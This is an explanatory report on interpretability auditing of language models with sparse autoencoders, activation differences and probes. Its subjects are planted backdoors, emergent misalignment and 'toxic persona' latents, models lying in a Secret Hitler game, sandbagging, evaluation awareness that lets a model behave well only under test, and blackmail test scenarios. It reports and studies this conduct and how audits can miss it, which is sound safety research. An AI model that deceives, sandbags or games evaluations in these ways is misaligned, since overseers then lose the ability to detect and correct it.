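That correction followed a warning about planted behaviours in general. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training a model on one narrow subject changes its activations even on text that has nothing to do with the subject. They studied 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each, they ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through both the fine-tuned model and its original, and recorded the middle layer at the first five tokens. At each position they then computed:

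δ = average of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

The fine-tuning affected more than its own subject, since δ contained readable information about that subject. When the researchers had the model translate δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training data. A model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced words such as "Culinary". Steering with δ while the model answered unrelated questions made it write text that resembled the training documents.

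Minder and colleagues gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models when it could ask them five questions, and for 82% when it could ask none. An agent that could only chat with the models reached 39% after 50 questions. The agents with δ also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

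The researchers think the cause is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can lower its training error by representing baking whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation along δ with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models then predicted their own training data worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

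Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the traces. With equal amounts of unrelated and narrow text, none of the agents could reliably identify even the general subject. The mixing also sometimes made models learn the planted facts less well, especially the smallest Llama. Broad training, like that used to turn a base model into a chat model, left few or no traces.

An outsider can apply this directly to the many published versions of Llama or Qwen fine-tuned for one purpose. Comparing such a model with its original takes a few thousand short texts and no SAE. Minder and colleagues found that the comparison still worked when they used the base model instead of the chat model from which the fine-tuning began. Their work gives little reason to expect a readable δ for R1, whose training was far broader.

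The finding weakens some audit results more than others. AuditBench's conversation-trained models were trained on as many ordinary conversations as planted ones, and the white-box tools were close to useless on them. Its document-trained models were trained only on documents about the planted behaviour, and the white-box tools gained a few points on them. This pattern would be expected if the tools were partly picking up the traces. Traces can't explain everything, because Cywiński and colleagues' white-box tools still helped with the gender model after the researchers had added the unrelated chat. In the sandbagging game, the team that prepared the models gave harmless quirks to two of the innocent ones, so that auditors could not win just by noticing that someone had fine-tuned a model.

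Narrow training also makes planted behaviours easier to find with black-box tools. In AuditBench, no white-box tool detected the behaviour of a model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. With a helper that made the model write users' messages, the investigator found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users kept saying they worked at Anthropic, because the model was reproducing its training conversations. A commercial model's training data is far more varied, so its invented users would be unlikely to reveal a behaviour this clearly.

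It is therefore uncertain whether either kind of tool would keep its advantage on a behaviour that arose by accident. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), which uses the same kind of test, calls it unclear whether the measured gains carry over to natural behaviours. An outsider who wants to rely on an SAE for R1 could at least run a harder test first. They could train one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write careless code after one unusual word, with ten times as much unrelated text mixed into the training data, and train a second copy on the unrelated text alone. Someone else would then apply the method the outsider plans to use on R1 to both copies, without knowing which is which. If that person can't tell the copies apart, the method is unlikely to explain R1.

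## Searching for the causes of behaviour that no researcher planted

When a behaviour arises by accident, there is no planted answer to check against, so the evidence has to come from the model. Suppose an outsider finds a latent that seems to make DeepSeek-R1 write careless code when the prompt mentions Tibet. Three findings together would justify calling it the cause:

- The latent is more active when R1 writes vulnerable programs than when it writes safe ones, including programs that the outsider did not use to find it.
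- Suppressing the latent makes the code safer, and strengthening it makes R1 write vulnerable code when the prompt doesn't mention Tibet.
- Simpler explanations fail. For example, a random direction of the same length has no such effect, and the latent doesn't simply respond to the word "Tibet".

These findings would locate the cause inside the model. Explaining why R1's training produced such a latent usually takes the training data as well.

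### Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model misbehave in general, has come closest to meeting this standard. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with vulnerable code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code. This behaviour falls between planted and natural, because the researchers chose the bad code but did not train the model to be malicious.

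Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect at OpenAI with bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. To find the cause, the researchers used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o using its own pre-training text. Their method is called model diffing:

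1. They ran 44 prompts that tend to bring out the misbehaviour through GPT-4o before and after the fine-tuning, and calculated how much each latent's average activity had changed.
2. They took the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most and steered the original GPT-4o with each one.
3. They adjusted the steering strength so that at most 10% of the answers were incoherent, and kept the ten latents that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly.
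4. They read the texts that activated those ten latents most.

The strongest latent responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal or a villain in fan fiction. It also responds to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's rules) that ask the model to play a character with no rules. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm. The researchers propose that a model learns many kinds of character from its pre-training text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, because that lowers the training error, and the model also takes on those characters' other behaviour.

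The evidence for this is strong by the standards of the field. The rise in the latent's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, including models fine-tuned on correct advice. The latent also became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while misbehaviour appeared in the tests only once the share reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. Strengthening the latent made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

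The latent does not fully explain the misbehaviour, though. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), suppressing it almost completely corrected the model trained on insecure code but not the one trained on bad legal advice. Strengthening each of the ten latents produced a different mixture of misbehaviours, and none matched that of a fine-tuned model.

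Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They knew the misbehaviour in advance, and a language model could detect it in a few answers. They also compared the model with a copy from just before a brief fine-tuning, so the cause was likely to be among the largest changes. To see how much depended on knowing the behaviour, they repeated the first step with the training prompts instead of the 44 test prompts. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An auditor who read those 100 might have noticed these four, but testing whether a latent causes a behaviour still requires knowing which behaviour to measure.

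*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes model diffing as comparing two models from before and after a problematic fine-tuning. Outsiders have no such pair for R1.

### Persona features in open-weight models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (Arditi and Chen, 2025) looked for similar latents in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Arditi and Chen's mentor worked at Anthropic, but they were outsiders to Meta and Alibaba and had to train their own SAEs. The SAEs had 131,072 latents each and were trained on 500 million activations, about 0.5% as many as OpenAI used. About 30% of the training text was chat, and about 0.5% was examples of bad advice and insecure code.

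The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice. They then recorded the activation at the last token before each reply, averaged it over many medical questions, and subtracted the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's. They took as candidates the 200 latents whose directions best matched this difference. They tested each candidate by steering the model with it on 32 multiple-choice questions, such as whether to return a lost wallet or keep the cash. They then chose ten latents per model by hand, using these results and the texts that activated each latent.

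One of Llama's ten features responds to prompts that ask a chatbot to play an evil character. Steering with it made Llama name a nuclear meltdown when offered a single wish. One of Qwen's features responds to descriptions of cruelty, and another to code for attacking websites. Removing all ten features from a model cut the rate of misaligned answers significantly but not to zero.

Arditi and Chen were surprised that many of these latents also became more active after fine-tuning on good medical advice, though usually less than after bad advice. They suggest, with very low confidence, that chat training suppresses such latents and that any further fine-tuning releases them a little. A rise in one of these latents is therefore weaker evidence of misalignment than a rise in OpenAI's toxic persona latent. The first results came from one fine-tuning run per model. In a quick check with three runs,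 all ten of Llama's latents were among the top 200 every time, but only five of Qwen's were.

Arditi and Chen's most useful finding for other outsiders is that an SAE trained only on pre-training text turned up substantially fewer relevant latents than SAEs trained with chat data, and that the bad examples didn't seem to be necessary. They are not very confident of this either. OpenAI succeeded with pre-training text alone, though its SAE had sixteen times as many latents.

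#### A larger test with better controls

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest open-weight study so far. Instead of training their own SAEs, they used Arditi and Chen's for Llama and Qwen, and Google's for Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. For each model and each of three subjects (medicine, law and security), they fine-tuned one version on harmful answers and another on good answers. Comparing the two removes any change that comes from fine-tuning on the subject itself.

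They read the labels of the 200 latents that differed most and chose 126 that seemed relevant across the four models, such as latents for manipulation. Of these, 25 made an aligned model misbehave. Steering Gemma 3 with a latent for jailbreak characters produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. The best latent in Gemma 2 reached 35%, which was also more than harmful fine-tuning. In Llama and Qwen, the best latents reached 25% and 16%, while harmful fine-tuning reached 27% in both. Each rate is based on 240 answers graded by GPT-4o-mini. The steering rates are the best results from many latents and strengths, so repeating the experiment would probably give somewhat lower rates.

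Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 latents chosen at random from the same top 200. The best coherent results averaged 0.06% to 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by label. So the misbehaviour is not a general side effect of steering, and in this case the automated labels were good enough to narrow the search.

They then tried to reverse the misalignment. Suppressing one Gemma 2 latent that responds to megalomaniacal declarations lowered the misalignment rate to about 1% in all three subjects. Strengthening latents that harmful fine-tuning had weakened also worked. In Llama fine-tuned on bad medical advice, strengthening a latent for the assistant describing its own role cut the rate from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a similar approach in GPT-4o, starting from the 1,000 latents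 whose activity had fallen most.

Suppressing the latents that caused the most misbehaviour in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not cure it across the three subjects. A latent can produce a behaviour without being the reason a particular model shows it. An auditor who made R1 write bad code by strengthening a latent would still need to show that suppressing it improves R1's code for requests that mention Tibet.

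Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found partial effects of the same kind in Qwen2.5 models. They took a persona direction from a misaligned model and added it to another model that shared only its pre-training. The second model then gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a misaligned model's own direction roughly halved its rate of misaligned answers, which had been 21%.

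| | Wang and colleagues | Arditi and Chen | Vetter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Four models, 7B to 27B |
| SAE | Developer's own, 2.1M latents | Their own, 131k latents | Public, 131k to 262k latents |
| Comparison | Before and after fine-tuning | Before and after fine-tuning | Harmful and good fine-tuning |
| Latents tested by steering | 1,000 | 200 per layer | 126, chosen by label |
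| Result of suppression | Nearly complete for some models | Partial | About 1% in the best cases |
| Main weakness | An easy audit, as the researchers say | Latents also rise after good advice | Relies on labels and a small set of questions |

#### Tracing the latents to their source

Vetter and colleagues also looked for pre-training texts that might have given rise to these latents. The training data for their four models is private, so they took a million web documents from Dolma 3, an open collection, and ranked them by how strongly they activated each latent. Many of the top documents described fictional villains or coercive control. Others shared only a tone, such as mockery.

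The researchers then fine-tuned models on these documents to see whether the texts cause misalignment. In most runs the models became incoherent, and few of their coherent answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning did cause misalignment when it used new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the documents as starting points. Gemma 3's rate of misaligned answers reached 10.4%, compared with 4.0% at the same settings for questions and answers based on random documents. These results may mean that fine-tuning ties an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer format or the machine-written wording matters more.

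An outsider can use an open collection in this way to learn what kind of text a latent responds to, but not whether the developer trained on any particular document. Vetter and colleagues say that their ranking does not show that these documents created the latents.

### Latents labelled as deception

Starting from labels worked less well for lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which one team hides its identity. Each model read an invented transcript of six rounds in which it was secretly the Fascist leader, and the other players then asked which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once, but each had only 2 to 30 trials, too few to compare how often they lie.

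The researchers then examined the lies with SAEs that others had published, and they describe their findings as preliminary. In Google's Gemma Scope, latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most of the examples. Only one, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. On Llama 3.3 70B, they used Goodfire's service to turn more than 100 deception-related latents up and down, and the model kept lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

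There are several possible reasons for this failure, and the experiment can't separate them. The labels may describe the wrong thing. A latent that responds to stories about betrayal could reasonably be labelled "deception", but a model's false claim to be on the other team contains no such story. The SAE may also have no latent for lying, or may have left the signal in its reconstruction error. The way the latents were changed may matter too, since Goodfire had found that suppressing a behaviour often takes changes to several at once, and the researchers seem to have changed them one by one. A model bluffing in a game that rewards bluffing also may not represent its answer as deceptive. A probe trained on raw activations from honest and dishonest answers in the same game would help narrow down the cause. If it worked where the latents failed, the problem would be in the SAE or its labels.

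The researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, and the SAE's overall pattern of activity separated the replies in which the model made the trade from those in which it refused. But in a smaller model's SAE, the latents that differed most included ones for quantity fields in structured data and for trade-execution code. These latents may reflect the form of a trading order rather than a decision to break the law. Making an illegal trade also differs from lying about it, so this result doesn't make up for the failure in the game.

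### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, is another behaviour that researchers usually find rather than plant. A model with this ability could behave well only during tests and so pass safety checks it ought to fail.

*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers made 480 probes by computing the average difference between activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, using six sets of examples at each of the model's 80 layers. They kept the best probe from each set and compared it with random probes and with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens. The best probes distinguished real evaluation prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use, and they also classified existing safety tests as tests. The researchers conclude that such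 tests look artificial to the model. A simpler possibility is that the probes learned a style that tests share, since the controls rule out length and special tokens but not subtler features of wording.

In the study, steering with SAE latents related to evaluation also partly uncovered sandbagging. This is better evidence than the probe results, because it links an internal direction to behaviour.

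#### Behaviour found only in the largest models

A 70B model can represent the difference between a test and real use without acting on it, so the probe results are compatible with Read and colleagues' finding of evaluation gaming and awareness in GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 but not in smaller models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studies representations and written statements separately in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using probes to measure what a model represents and a language model to judge what it writes about being tested.

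Read and colleagues' result limits what an outsider can learn from small models, because most public tools are available for these models but they may not show the behaviour at all. The risk is smaller for emergent misalignment, which researchers have reproduced in models from 7 billion parameters up to GPT-4o. It probably appears across this range because all of these models learned about villains and sarcasm from similar text. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 differ from smaller models in training as well as size, so size may not explain why they behave differently.

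The AI Security Institute tried a method on GLM-5 that Anthropic had used to suppress evaluation awareness in its own model. Researchers build a direction from contrasting prompts, steer the model with it, and check whether the model behaves worse once it no longer treats the situation as a test. In this test, the model has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Smith, in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, reports that directions built from unrelated contrasts, such as where to place books, changed the rate of blackmail just as much. If so, researchers can conclude little from a change in behaviour after steering until they have compared it with the effects of several irrelevant directions.

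Evaluation awareness can also be hard to see in a model's text. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently under evaluation. Steering it towards recognising a test made it behave more as it would in a test, but its written mentions of testing did not rise in proportion. The paper also describes nine ways of steering Kimi K2.5, the most evaluation-aware open-weight model in the study. Removing system-prompt instructions to reflect on its own thinking eliminated a model's awareness, even in capable models. An auditor could try this black-box change in an afternoon.

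The most recent figures also come from black-box tests. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, measured evaluation awareness at 60% for Kimi K2.6 and 39% for GLM 5.1. These figures are based only on the models' behaviour, so they don't identify its cause.

A model's developer can go further than an outsider. *Tim Hua's Shortform* summarises how Anthropic studied the same problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The model became more aware of evaluation during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, and SAE latents related to evaluation became more active over the same period. Steering with those latents made the model mention evaluation less often. Anthropic could connect the latents to a stage of training because it had its own SAE and copies of the model saved during training,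 neither of which an outsider studying Kimi K2.5 has.

No published case appears to show an outsider's SAE explaining a serious failure of a frontier-scale model. Among the closest examples, Goodfire's SAEs for R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking contain latents that steer reasoning, but Goodfire did not use them to explain a harmful behaviour. The institute's steering of GLM-5 concerned a harmful behaviour, but it used directions built from prompts instead of an SAE. The largest model in Vetter and colleagues' study has 27 billion parameters, about a twenty-fifth as many as R1.

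### Political framing in Qwen

R1 has refused to write code for Falun Gong, so political censorship is a natural subject for an outsider with interpretability tools. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) examined a related behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba chat model that refuses some political questions and describes unrest in terms of public order.

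Their method addresses a problem that affects every SAE built for a single model. An auditor who finds a latent for media suspension during unrest can't tell whether it is peculiar to Qwen or present in every language model. Wu and Che's atlas supplies a standard for comparison. It is a dictionary of 65,536 latents that several models share:

1. Four models, for example Llama, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, read the same text. A program lines up their tokens by character position, because each model cuts up words differently.
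2. One encoder turns the four models' activations at each position into a single set of latent values. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds its activations from those values.
3. A language model labels the latents once.
4. To audit Qwen, the researchers run it on the same text and fit only a new decoder, D, which predicts Qwen's activations from the other models' latent values, z.
5. They train a second SAE on whatever the prediction misses.

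In symbols, the second SAE learns from:

leftover = Qwen's activation − D · z

The prediction should capture whatever all four reference models compute in the same way, leaving whatever is peculiar to Qwen in the leftover. The labels can be reused across audits, so each new model needs only a small fit and a small SAE.

Wu and Che first tested the method on planted behaviours. They trained Mistral and Qwen to promote an invented dessert brand, Ptolemy's astronomy or the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the latent that stood out most in the leftover was the planted one. On Mistral, the best matching latent ranked 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder, a dictionary shared between two models. They ranked latents by comparing prompts that triggered the planted behaviour with prompts that did not, which they could do only because they knew the behaviour in advance. Narrow fine-tuning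 also leaves traces that are unusually easy to find.

For the political test, they compared 96 transcripts on political subjects with 96 on other subjects. Qwen's leftover contained a group of latents for emergency restrictions, suspending the media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments that gave less weight to individual rights. Changing the activations along this group reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and reduced the share of answers framed around law and order on another set from 100% to 42%. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed.

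So the latents do influence what Qwen writes about politics. The evidence that they are peculiar to Qwen is weaker. The prediction left 73% of the variance in Qwen's activations unexplained, and 59% even in Mistral's, so a latent could be there because the fit was poor rather than because Qwen is unusual. The unexplained part of Mistral's activations also contained political latents, including some for denying protest permits in the name of public order. Wu and Che say that the finding depends on the reference models, which were all trained in the West, and that adding one with a history closer to Qwen's might make the group of latents disappear. They also found no political prompts on which Qwen behaved neutrally, and they used an automated rubric to score the answers.

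The latents also don't show how Qwen came to write this way. Alibaba might have trained the model to refuse certain questions, or rewarded cautious answers. The pre-training text might have contained many official accounts of unrest, or Alibaba might have filtered out other accounts. Each of these could produce similar latents. An outsider could narrow the possibilities by giving the same prompts to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. If the latents are just as active there, the cause probably lies in the pre-training text. If they are active only in the chat version, it probably lies in the later training.

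The same method could in principle be used on R1. The reference models can stay small, so most of the computation would go into recording R1's activations on the shared text. But a linear prediction from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters would probably miss much of what a 671-billion-parameter model computes. The unpredicted part would then include R1's ordinary abilities along with any peculiarity about Tibet. Larger reference models would be better, but each would have to run on all the text used to train the atlas.
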